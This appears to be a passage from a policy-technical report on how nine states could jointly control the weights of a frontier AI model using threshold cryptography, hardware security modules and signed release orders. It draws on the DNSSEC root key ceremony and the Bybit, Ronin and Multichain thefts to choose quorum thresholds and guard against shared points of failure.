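The encryption prevents anyone with only ciphertext, including a group of five states, from reading the weights, whatever machines they build. A signed order restricts only devices that check it, and a state with plaintext weights can ignore it. But the order can limit where the model runs and for how long, which encryption alone can't do.

A joint project can make each depend on the other:

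1. Each machine at the site generates a key pair inside protected hardware, and the order lists the public keys.
2. Six states sign the order.
3. Each state's decryption device checks the signature, the date, and whether the hash in the order matches the label on the ciphertext. If everything is in order, the device computes its partial decryption and encrypts it for the listed machines.
4. The machines check the order again, open the checkpoint, run only the named software, and erase the data key and the weights when the order expires.

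In this design, nobody can obtain a partial decryption through the normal procedure without a signed order. The design works best if different people in each state control the two shares. For example, the foreign ministry could hold the signing share and the cybersecurity agency the decryption share. An intruder would then have to compromise six ministries and six agencies. If one official keeps both shares in one device, the second share adds little security. The officials also have to know that the order on their screen is the one they are signing.

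The last step is the weakest because it depends on machines in the host state's territory. If the host can extract the data key from them, it can still decrypt the weights after the expiry date.

### Who approved the release?

Nine states can form 84 groups of six, and a FROST signature doesn't show which group produced it. If a deployment goes badly, the signature proves that a quorum approved it, but any government can claim to have been one of the three that didn't sign. The coordinator would know which states signed, but accountability would then depend on the coordinator's records.

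This anonymity is sometimes deliberate. Benaloh and colleagues combine the guardians' proofs of correct decryption into one, so a verifier cannot see which guardians took part. Their protocol is more complicated than publishing a separate proof from each guardian, but they chose it mainly because it makes an election simpler to check.

The simplest alternative is for each state to sign the order with its own key. Each device stores nine public keys and accepts an order with at least six valid signatures. The states don't need a shared signing key or a second signing round, and they can use any standard signature scheme they trust. Six Ed25519 signatures take up 384 bytes instead of 64, which is negligible next to a two-terabyte model. More elaborate multisignature schemes compress them into one short signature that still identifies the signers.

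Threshold signatures still have two advantages. Devices need only one public key, which can stay the same when states join or leave, and a powerful member can't easily punish a smaller one for its vote. Accountable threshold schemes offer a compromise by hiding the signers from outsiders but letting anyone with a tracing key identify them. The states could give that key to a court. For release orders, separate signatures seem the better default, because they're hard to get wrong and governments should be answerable for a decision of this size.

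No signature scheme can identify states that bypass the procedure, because six states can secretly pool their partial decryptions and open a checkpoint without signing anything.

### Tracing a sold share

An official might also sell a state's share. If investigators find the share itself, they can tell whose it is. A careful seller would therefore hide it in a program that takes the missing shares from the buyer as input and outputs the secret. Traceable secret sharing is meant to let investigators identify the seller by testing such a program.

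In the 3-of-5 example, suppose that someone in state 5 has sold a program that outputs 42 when the buyer enters the shares of states 1 and 3. An investigator who has those shares enters 65 for state 1 instead of 64, and the output rises from 42 to 56, so state 1's multiplier is 14. By Lagrange's formula, this multiplier is also 3/2 × x/(x − 1), where x is the number of the share inside the program. Solving for x modulo 97 gives 5.

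A clever seller would write a program that detects or misleads such tests. Researchers working on traceable schemes try to guarantee that tracing works anyway and that nobody can frame an innocent holder. The investigator must still obtain the program. Tracing is much harder if m holders collude. In threshold ElGamal, they can compute the private key s and sell it, and s is the same whichever group computed it. Cryptographers have designed threshold decryption schemes that make even such a group traceable, but these are at an early stage. With any of these schemes, the group could still decrypt the model and sell the weights, which contain no trace of the key shares.

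### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer running the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994 could derive ElGamal's private key s from its public key y without any shares. Raising the threshold would not prevent this, because the public key is published even in a nine-of-nine scheme.

AES-256, the standard cipher for encrypting large files, resists quantum attacks much better. The best general quantum attack known, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many to be practical. Shamir's guarantee holds against unlimited computing power, including a quantum computer's. A checkpoint encrypted with AES-256 under a Shamir-shared key therefore stays secure, as long as the states send the shares over quantum-resistant channels and do not publish Feldman's commitments.

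With ElGamal, a spy can copy the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key now and wait for a quantum computer that can unwrap the key. Most of a model's commercial value will probably be gone in fifteen years, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so then, on much cheaper hardware.

The states' encryption has to be quantum-resistant from the first checkpoint, but they can change their signature scheme later, when quantum computers come closer. An order forged in 2041 achieves nothing if the devices stopped accepting the old public key years before.

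### Standards in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main standards effort. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invite teams to submit threshold versions of NIST's own algorithms and of others. They warn that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures and public-key encryption by 2035, though it may still permit hybrids, which combine an old scheme with a post-quantum one and remain secure if either one does.

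Teams presented 60 previews in three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October 2026. Next they must submit full specifications with open-source code and performance tests. The original deadline was 19 October, but NIST has said it will confirm dates only after the third round. Brandão and Peralta expect a first report in about 2027, which may recommend further work, so formal standards are probably some years away.

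Threshold signatures are further along than threshold decryption. Three of the previews, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are threshold versions of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, although the teams behind Mithril and TALUS report that patents may apply. For decryption, one team proposes a threshold version of HQC, which NIST is still standardizing, and others offer new lattice-based schemes. NIST's list describes no entry as threshold ML-KEM, even though ML-KEM is NIST's existing post-quantum standard for sending keys. A possible reason, based on Shoup and Gennaro's analysis, is that many encryption schemes, including ML-KEM, test whether a ciphertext is genuine only after decrypting it. A quorum would have to run this test jointly on secret data, which takes far more work than raising a number to a power.

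States that want a quorum before then can get most of the benefit from ordinary ML-KEM. The training computer splits each data key into nine Shamir shares, encrypts each share with a different state's public key, and stores the nine packets beside the checkpoint. To open the checkpoint, six states decrypt their packets and send the shares, encrypted, to the chosen machine. The machine reassembles the data key, which it would also obtain through threshold decryption, and no state shares its long-term private key. The packets use about 14 kilobytes per checkpoint. However, when a state joins or replaces a stolen key, the project has to make new packets for every checkpoint it has kept, whereas with threshold ElGamal it would only have to issue new shares of a single key.

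## What do hardware security modules add, and how do they fail?

Whichever of these methods the states choose, each state has to guard a secret for years and use it occasionally. On an ordinary computer, the secret sits in memory during use, where an administrator or intruder can copy it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does calculations with them internally. Banks use HSMs to check customers' PINs, and large cloud companies rent them out by the hour.

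### What the device does

An HSM generates keys with its own random number generator. A connected computer sends it data and the name of a key, and gets back a signature or a decrypted message, but not the key. Keys leave the device only in encrypted form, for backup. If sensors detect that someone is opening the case, the device erases its keys.

The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades such devices on four levels:

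| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 3 is probably enough for a device in a state's own ministry. A state that has to leave its device in another state's building should want level 4, because the host could tamper with it undisturbed.

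An accredited laboratory tests each device model, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart jointly issue the certificate. The certificate covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware (the device's built-in software), so the owner may have to choose between installing an urgent security fix and keeping the device certified.

An HSM can't distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. An attacker who controls the connected computer can use a key through the device without ever seeing the key, and badly configured devices will even reveal keys. In 2003 Jolyon Clulow described an attack that reveals keys through PKCS#11, the usual programming interface for HSMs. The attacker asks the device to encrypt key A with key B, as if for a backup, then submits the result as an ordinary message for decryption with key B. The device returns key A in plaintext. The remedy is to forbid any key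 from both encrypting other keys and decrypting messages, but the owner has to configure this correctly.

### Quorums enforced by a device and by mathematics

Many HSMs can enforce a quorum themselves. In Amazon's AWS CloudHSM, the device stores the approvers' public keys. A user who wants to perform a protected operation gets a token from the device and collects the approvers' signatures on it. The device carries out the operation if there are enough valid signatures.

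The device holds the whole key at all times, and the threshold m is only a setting. Someone who finds a flaw in the firmware, or can replace the firmware, needs no approvers. Nine states that shared one such HSM would depend entirely on that device and on whoever maintained it.

Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM uses a cryptographic quorum, but only for recovery. To activate the service, the customer supplies between three and ten public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys recovery should require. The service then encrypts the "security domain", a file needed to restore the HSM elsewhere, with a key that it splits using Shamir's scheme. Microsoft can't open this file. But in daily operation the HSM holds complete keys and uses them for anyone with the right permissions. If nine governments each kept one of the recovery keys, restoring the HSM might require six of them to agree,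 but a single administrator could use its keys without their agreement.

For a joint AI project, each state should have its own HSM that holds only that state's secret share. Breaking into one device then yields only one share, and the requirement for six shares does not depend on any device's settings.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented HSM quorum protects a key that much of the internet relies on, the root key signing key (KSK) of the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and its security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures so that software can detect forged answers. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, in a chain that starts with the root KSK. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) operates the root KSK through an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that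 coordinates internet names.

About four times a year, a group of people meets at one of two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. There the KSK signs the keys with which the US company Verisign will sign the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org, for the next quarter. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles to reach and activate the HSM:

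| Barrier | People needed |
|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Safes holding the HSMs and the credentials | One of two controllers for the first safe, and one of two for the second |
| HSM | Three of seven crypto officers |

Each site has its own seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Another seven volunteers, the recovery key share holders, hold shares of the key that decrypts the backup copies of the KSK, and any five of them can reconstruct it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each share holder to prove once a year that they still have their share.

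The participants follow a written script, and they check that the hash of Verisign's request matches before the HSM signs anything. ICANN streams video of the ceremonies. The scripts, audit logs and photographs are also public, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*. IANA (2026) reported that the root key audit for the period ending in November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception.

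The practice statement puts the chance that enough people will conspire at less than one in a million, if 5% of trusted persons are dishonest. That figure depends on all the barriers together. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270, and the other roles reduce it much further. But the calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent. The administrators and safe controllers work for the same organisation and could all receive the same order, and allied governments are hardly independent either.

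A determined operator could activate the HSM without the help of any officer. The officers take home only a metal key to a deposit box, and the credentials that activate the HSM stay in that box, inside the operator's safe. The operator could drill the boxes open. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) provides for doing this, on film, if the officers can't attend and time is short. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy.

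This is a sensible choice for DNSSEC. If signatures expire, domain names stop working for everyone whose software checks them, whereas if the operator misuses the key, a new one can be published. The cameras and damaged boxes would also make misuse hard to hide. With model weights, discovering misuse afterwards is too late, because the host may already have copied them. The recovery key share holders are the better example for an AI project. They keep their shares in tamper-evident bags in widely separated places under their own control, so the operator can't bypass them by drilling open boxes in El Segundo.

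### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony was due to take place, staff in El Segundo found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith had to drill it open, and the ceremony took place four days late, on 16 February. The delay did no harm because the signatures were for the quarter starting in April.

The pandemic was a harder test because the officers could no longer travel. On 7 April 2020, IANA added a scenario to its disaster procedure that allows a ceremony to produce signatures further in advance during a prolonged disruption. The officers sent their deposit-box keys by courier and followed the next ceremony remotely. It took place on 23 April and covered three quarters instead of one, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. A ceremony in February 2021 covered another three quarters. The operator stored the unused signatures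 and released them to Verisign as needed.

It would be risky for states to prepare for a crisis by making their partial decryptions in advance, because whoever guards six of them can open the checkpoint without asking anyone. It would be safer for each state to keep a second HSM and a trained deputy at another site, perhaps in an embassy. These spares also help protect against permanent loss of a share, which is a larger problem than a missed meeting.

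### Replacing the root key

Replacing an HSM model can take years if it requires a new key. IANA generated a new root key in April 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs, a model named Keyper, were nearing the end of their life. ICANN says that the move to new HSMs required a new key, so IANA generated KSK-2024 in April 2024. It published the key in the root zone in January 2025 to give software around the world 21 months to adopt it.

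KSK-2024 replaced the previous DNSSEC root key on 11 October 2026, the second such replacement since signing of the root began in 2010. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major outages, but relayed complaints about older mail servers and about a router whose firmware contained only the old key. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the root zone for 22 March.

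The machines that check release orders also need the new public key whenever the states change theirs. A joint project would have thousands of machines in known places, so updating them should take weeks rather than years. The update should still start before support for the old HSMs ends.

### The Bybit theft

An HSM or similar device can keep its key secret and still sign the wrong thing. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit had kept the ether in a wallet that required approval from several people, each of whom signed with a separate key held on a hardware device.

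Investigators found that the thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, and altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The hardware devices received a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet, and displayed it in a form that was hard to interpret. The signers approved it, so the thieves obtained valid signatures without stealing any of the keys.

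A higher threshold would not have helped, because every signer relied on the same page. A quorum protects against a deceived signer only if the others read the order from a different source. If the project office in the host state supplies the portal where nine governments read release orders, someone who controls that portal can show all nine an order for a two-week safety test while they sign one for public deployment.

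### Checking an order on one's own equipment

Each state therefore has to verify the release order on equipment that it controls, before its HSM signs the order or helps to decrypt anything. Most HSMs have no suitable screen, so the state needs a separate computer that it uses for nothing else. The check could go as follows:

1. The computer reads the order and displays every field from the exact bytes that the HSM will sign.
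2. It compares the checkpoint's hash with the state's own record, made when the training system saved the checkpoint.
3. It compares the software measurement with one that the state's engineers have produced by compiling the source code themselves.
4. An official reads the order's hash to colleagues in other states by telephone. If the hashes differ, someone has sent different orders to different states.

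Limiting an order to a fixed list of fields, with no executable code, can make it easier to check and leaves much less room for deception. Bybit's transaction could contain instructions to run other programs, which few people can judge from a small screen.

A matching hash proves that the states are referring to the same file, but not that the file is the model the project office describes. To confirm that, the states need test results tied to the same hash, preferably from testers they chose.

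Small states that find this burdensome could share one open-source program, but each should inspect and compile it independently on its own computers. A government that reads its orders on a partner's computer in effect gives that partner control of its vote.

### Whose HSMs to trust

The state's own computer can check what goes into the HSM, but the state has to trust the maker about what happens inside. The large makers are based in a few countries. Thales is French, Utimaco is German, and Entrust and Marvell are American. Some of MacAskill's nine founding members would probably have to import their devices.

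Governments have misplaced this kind of trust before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world for decades. From 1970, the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly owned the company and had some machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages.

The simplest way to subvert a modern HSM is through its firmware. The device accepts an update only if the maker has signed it, so a thief, an employee, or a government with legal power over the maker could use the signing key to sign firmware that exports the owner's keys. The makers of AI accelerators hold similar signing keys. Installing an update normally requires the owner's approval. A state that owns an HSM can refuse updates, but this leaves known flaws open, and these can be serious. In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a French maker of hardware wallets, showed they could extract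 all the keys from a major vendor's HSM without logging in. They also bypassed its signature check and installed their own firmware. The vendor released fixes.

A rigged random number generator is harder to notice. A partial decryption has only one correct value, so the device can't leak anything through it, but the accompanying proof contains a random number. In the earlier example, state 1 drew 20, received the challenge 3 and published the response 18. Someone who knew that the device would draw 20 could compute (18 − 20)/3 modulo 97, which is 64, the state's share. The proof would still be valid, and no test of the published numbers would reveal the leak. Some bitcoin wallets guard against this by letting the connected computer contribute to the random number and check that the device used the contribution. Standard HSM interfaces generally don't offer this.

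Certification reduces the risk of simple mistakes but doesn't eliminate it. In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in Czechia found that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys for about five years. An attacker could compute the private key from the public one, at a cost that was realistic for shorter keys. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with these chips. As far as anyone knows, the flaw was accidental, and a deliberate weakness would be harder for evaluators to find. Certifiers also have loyalties, so a state that worries about the US government gains little reassurance when NIST certifies an American device.

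### Different makers for different states

The usual safeguard is to avoid depending on any one maker. With nine states and a threshold of six, no maker should supply modules to more than three states. A fault that disables all of one maker's devices then leaves six states able to act, and a backdoor in those devices exposes only three of the six shares needed.

This requires at least three makers. With exactly three, any two could together assemble a quorum. If four makers supplied three, two, two and two states respectively, at least three of the makers would be needed to assemble one.

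The states should count devices by their maker's jurisdiction as well as by brand. If the United States could compel the makers that supply five other members, it could combine their shares with its own to reach the quorum, even if the devices came from two competing companies.

IANA's move from the Keyper to Thales's Luna illustrates the extra work of supporting two HSM models. In March 2024, IANA revised its policy to cover both at once. Keyper keys travel between sites on encrypted smartcards, Luna keys travel in backup HSMs, and each model has its own recovery procedure. A joint project would avoid some of this work because no state would have to load its share into another state's device. But each state would need spares and trained staff for its own model.

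Software is the larger obstacle. PKCS#11 covers ordinary signatures and decryption, but not FROST or the proofs in threshold decryption. The states would have to write special code for each maker's device and test every combination, and that code might fall outside the device's certificate. Separate signatures and a separately encrypted packet for each state require only standard operations, which is a good reason to prefer them. The HSM should re-encrypt the packet's share internally for the chosen machine, so that the connected computer never sees the share unencrypted.

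One advantage of threshold ElGamal is that a state that trusts no single maker can split its share between two HSMs of different makes. State 1 could keep its share of 64 as 50 in one device and 14 in the other, with 50 drawn at random. Each device raises u to its own number, and the product of the results is the state's partial decryption. A backdoor in one device then reveals nothing about the share. But the state can't take part if either device fails, so it needs a spare of each. Nine states would therefore need 36 HSMs, at some tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The devices would cost very little compared with a training run, but testing them would take considerable work.

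## How many states should have to agree?

A thief needs m shares to open a checkpoint. If n − m + 1 shares are unavailable, because their holders have lost them or refuse to use them, nobody can open it. With nine states, raising the threshold by one means that a thief must steal one more share, but also that the members can lose one fewer and still open the checkpoint.

Shamir suggested making the number of shares one less than twice the threshold, so nine states with one share each would choose a threshold of five. They could then lose four shares and still recover the key, and a thief who obtained four of the remaining five would learn nothing about it. Five is also the lowest threshold that prevents two groups with no member in common from each opening the model. With a threshold of six, any two quorums have at least three states in common, so rival factions could issue contradictory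 release orders only if at least three states signed both.

### If shares fail independently

Let p be the chance that a thief obtains any one share during the life of the project, and q the chance that its holder loses it. If the shares fail independently, the binomial distribution gives

P(theft) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n − m + 1 to n

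where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k shares out of n. The table shows the results for nine states with p and q both at 5%. The 5% figures are illustrative.

| Threshold m | Missing shares that cause lockout | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 in 100,000 | 3.3 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.2 in a million | 6.4 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.6 in 100 million | 0.8% |
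| 8 | 2 | 3.4 in 10 billion | 7.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 in a trillion | 37% |

Requiring unanimity is a poor choice because it carries a 37% chance of losing the model, and theft is already very unlikely with a threshold of six or seven. The choice among the lower thresholds depends on how much worse a theft would be than a lockout. Moving from five to six reduces the expected harm if a theft would be more than 19 times as bad, while moving from six to seven does so only if it would be more than about 6,900 times as bad. A lockout could cost the members a model worth billions of dollars, but a theft could put a dangerous model in hostile hands permanently, so six looks reasonable on these figures.

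### If shares fail together

These figures assume that the shares fail independently. If all nine always failed together, theft and lockout would each have a 5% chance at every threshold, and the quorum would protect against neither. Real states fall somewhere between these two cases, but even a small risk common to all of them can matter more than all the risks in the table.

The five English-speaking countries among MacAskill's nine founders form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A spy in one country's intelligence service, or a flaw in a system they all use, might expose several shares. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one such breach exposes all five. With a threshold of six, the thief then needs one of the other four shares, and has an 18.5% chance of getting it. The total chance of theft rises from 1.2 in a million to 1.9 in 1,000, which is about 1,600 times as high.

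The added risk also strengthens the case for raising the threshold from six to seven, which is now worthwhile if a theft would be at least 4.5 times as bad as a lockout, rather than 6,900 times. The case for six therefore depends much more on how separate the allies' security systems are than on how well each state guards its own share.

A shared supplier has a similar effect. If all nine states buy their HSMs from one maker, and there is a 1% chance that its devices contain a backdoor, the chance of theft is at least 1%. If each maker carries an independent 1% risk, the three-maker split described earlier lowers the chance to about 3.6 in 10,000, and the four-maker split to about 0.9 in 10,000.

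A common host mainly increases the risk of lockout. Suppose four states keep their devices, and the only copies of their shares, in the same building near the data centre. If there is a 1% chance that a fire destroys the building or the host state seizes it, the chance of lockout rises from 0.06% to 1.1%.

These probabilities are hard to estimate, but the states can do a useful check without them. They can list every supplier, building, network, contractor and government that could affect more than one share, and count how many shares each could affect. With a threshold of six, nothing on the list should be able to affect four shares, which is enough for lockout, or six, which is enough for theft.

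### The Ronin theft

Well-funded thieves have attacked quorums in the cryptocurrency industry, and some of those quorums turned out to have far fewer independent holders than they appeared to. The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between the Ethereum network and Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. It had nine validators, each with its own signing key, and five had to approve a withdrawal.

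Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), a fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, the Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

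Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, describes how attackers then compromised one Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing, reached the company's four validators, and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put the loss at $625 million. Sky Mavis noticed only on 29 March, after a user failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

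If each key had faced an independent 5% risk of theft, a thief would have had a 3.3 in 100,000 chance of obtaining five. But Sky Mavis needed only one other validator to reach the threshold, even without the leftover permission. That permission let an intruder in the company approve withdrawals without breaking into a second organisation.

Ronin said it chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the network, so a higher threshold might have delayed withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight of nine, as Fortune (2022) also reported. This made a repeat harder, but any two validators could then halt the bridge. Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to increase it to 21 and eventually to more than 100. That diagnosis seems incomplete, because nine validators would have been much safer if each had been run by a separate organisation,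 and a hundred would add little if Sky Mavis ran most of them.

### The Multichain collapse

Multichain, another cryptocurrency bridge, suffered both lockout and loss in 2023. It used multi-party computation, in which several servers use a key jointly without assembling it. One customer, the Fantom Foundation, later sued, claiming that the terms of use promised servers "incapable of one-person control" (*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, Singapore High Court, 2024).

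On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The Block reported that the servers ran under his personal cloud account, so the people who normally signed transactions lost access.

In early July, someone moved more than $120 million out of the bridge (the court gives over $127 million, on 7 July). According to DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*, Multichain could not identify who had done it. Zhaojun's sister then moved another $220 million to a wallet she controlled, saying she wanted to preserve it, and police reportedly detained her too. The company shut down. Its account remains untested, because it did not take part in the court case and the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account of the facts. But Multichain itself announced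 that access to the servers lay with Zhaojun and the police.

The cryptography may have worked, but one person controlled the account on which all the servers ran, so the number of servers made no difference. A joint AI project would make the same mistake if it let one contractor run all nine states' devices, even if each device held a different share. An independent security researcher told DL News that audits of bridges should cover the legal entities behind the keys and the risk of physical coercion, as well as the code. It would be sensible for states to audit the same things, and they should do so regularly because temporary permissions like the one at Ronin are easy to forget.

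### Blocs among MacAskill's nine founders

The founders fall naturally into two blocs: the Five Eyes and the four chip-supply states (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). With equal shares and a threshold of six, their powers are as follows:

| Group | Shares | Can open the weights | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Chip-supply states | 4 | No | Yes |
| United States | 1 | No | No |
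| The eight founders other than the United States | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Every quorum must include at least one chip-supply state and at least two Five Eyes members. The Five Eyes still have the advantage, because they need to persuade only one of the four chip-supply states, just as Sky Mavis needed only one more validator. If the United States presses the alliance's smaller members to contribute their shares, they may find it hard to refuse. With those shares, the United States would need only one chip-supply state to reach a quorum.

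The United States has much less formal power over the keys than over the votes. It holds 52% of the votes, enough to veto any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, but 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders do not include it. Any of those 28 groups could therefore open the weights after the United States had lawfully vetoed a release.

### Making the keys match the treaty

Weighted shares are the obvious remedy. Shamir's example is a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives the president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and three executives can sign together. Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb's *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing* motivates such schemes with the example of shareholders who own different amounts of a company, and MacAskill would allocate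 votes in a similar way.

Copying his percentages into the key shares would work badly, however. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the equity in total, or about 1.9% each if divided equally, and the remaining 33% is for other countries and investors. Suppose that only the founders hold key shares, in proportion to their equity. If the threshold is two thirds of the founders' combined 67 points, the United States can open the weights alone. If it is two thirds of all 100 points, the founders have only a third of a point to spare, so all nine must agree.

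Forethought's draft treaty has a similar problem with votes. Companies can buy equity but don't get voting rights, and the project would sell shares to non-founding members in stages. If no more than 78 points of equity carry votes, the United States' 52 points are at least two thirds of the vote. The United States might therefore be able to approve a release by itself in the early years, depending on how the project counts unsold equity. Counting founding members as well as equity would prevent this, but the draft doesn't do so.

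The key rule that best fits the main text is "the United States and five of the other eight". Other countries' votes may still be needed to reach two thirds, but they hold no keys. The states could implement this rule by giving the United States four shares and each of the other eight one, with a threshold of nine. The United States and five others would have the nine shares required, while the United States and four others would have only eight, as would the other eight without the United States. Although the United States has nearly 28 times as much equity as each other founder, it needs only four times as many key shares to have a veto.

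Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, give another way to build this rule. They divide the secret in layers, using addition where several parties must all agree and Shamir's scheme where only a certain number must. In the earlier example, the secret is 42 and the arithmetic is modulo 97. The dealer could draw 60 at random and give it to the United States. The other part is 79, because 60 + 79 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. The dealer then divides 79 among the other eight states with a threshold of five. Each state holds one share of the usual size. The method also works with threshold ElGamal, because the parts still add up to the private key.

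If the United States has a veto, nobody can unlock the weights without its share, so the chance of lockout rises from 0.06% to 5%. The United States could divide its share among three of its own agencies and let any two of them use it. If each agency had an independent 5% chance of losing its part, the chance of lockout would fall to 0.8%.

It is less clear that the division of keys should match the treaty's division of votes. If the United States had a veto over the keys and seized the data centres, as MacAskill fears, the other eight states could not decrypt their own copies of the checkpoints elsewhere. But the United States might refuse to join a project whose partners could decrypt the weights against its will. MacAskill gives it a majority of the votes because he thinks the project would not be feasible otherwise.

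One compromise is to require the American signature on every release order while keeping equal shares of the decryption key. The project's machines would enforce this American veto in normal operation, but six other states could still bypass it on their own hardware if the United States defected. The United States would have to accept that its veto depended partly on trust, just as the other states must accept this about any promise concerning data centres on American soil.

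### Rules that weights cannot express

Some reasonable rules can't be expressed with weights. Benaloh and Leichter prove this for "A and B, or C and D". Each pair must reach the threshold, so the heavier member of each pair has at least half the required weight. Those two heavier members can open the secret together, which the rule forbids.

A rule that requires support from both blocs runs into the same difficulty. Suppose that opening the weights takes at least three Five Eyes members and at least two chip-supply states. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Japan would qualify, as would Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Germany. The same ten places can be rearranged into two groups that don't qualify, one with all five Five Eyes members and the Netherlands, and the other with Canada, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The states' combined weight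 hasn't changed, so if both original groups reach the threshold, at least one of the new groups must reach it too.

The layered method handles this rule easily. The dealer splits 42 into 60 and 79 as before, then divides 60 among the Five Eyes with a threshold of three and 79 among the chip-supply states with a threshold of two. The next table compares the rules, using the same 5% figures. The middle column adds the 1% chance of a breach that exposes all five Five Eyes shares.

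| Rule | Thefts per million, independent | Thefts per million, with Five Eyes breach | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six | 1.2 | 1,900 | 0.06% |
| Any seven | 0.03 | 140 | 0.8% |
| United States and five others | 0.8 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Three Five Eyes and two chip-supply states | 16 | 160 | 0.2% |

The two-bloc rule protects against a breach of the Five Eyes almost as well as a threshold of seven, with about a fifth of the lockout risk. This is because it requires a second share from outside the alliance, and only those outside shares would still be secure after such a breach. The rule protects less well against independent thefts, because five states can be enough to release the weights. It also lets any three members of either bloc prevent a release, and it would formalise a division that the project might prefer to play down.

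Benaloh and Leichter show that their method can implement more complicated rules. It works for any access structure in which adding members to an authorised group never makes it unauthorised. However, the shares can become enormous when there are many holders. Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues report in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* that, for more than thirty years, the best general schemes had shares that grew almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n holders.

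Share size hardly matters for nine states. Even if the dealer divides the key separately for every minimal authorised group, no state can need more than 70 shares, or about two kilobytes. The main constraint is that ministers and auditors have to understand the rule, which is a good reason to prefer a plain threshold unless a bloc or a veto matters a great deal.

### Different thresholds for different acts

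MacAskill's main text sets the same threshold for deploying a model and for releasing its weights. A higher threshold for release would do the members little harm, because if a threshold of eight prevents a publication that most of them want, they still have the model and can try again later. A 7% chance of lockout is therefore much easier to accept for publishing the weights than for using them.

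The states can require eight signatures on an order to publish, but the decryption key can't enforce that rule, because six of them can decrypt the weights and publish them without an order. To prevent this cryptographically, the states would have to require eight shares for every decryption, which would also raise the risk of lockout for ordinary work.

They can, however, set different thresholds for different checkpoints, since each has its own data key. Releasing an early checkpoint with modest abilities could require the agreement of five states, and releasing the finished model seven. The project would have to choose each threshold when it saves the checkpoint, possibly before anyone has tested it, so the higher threshold is the safer default.

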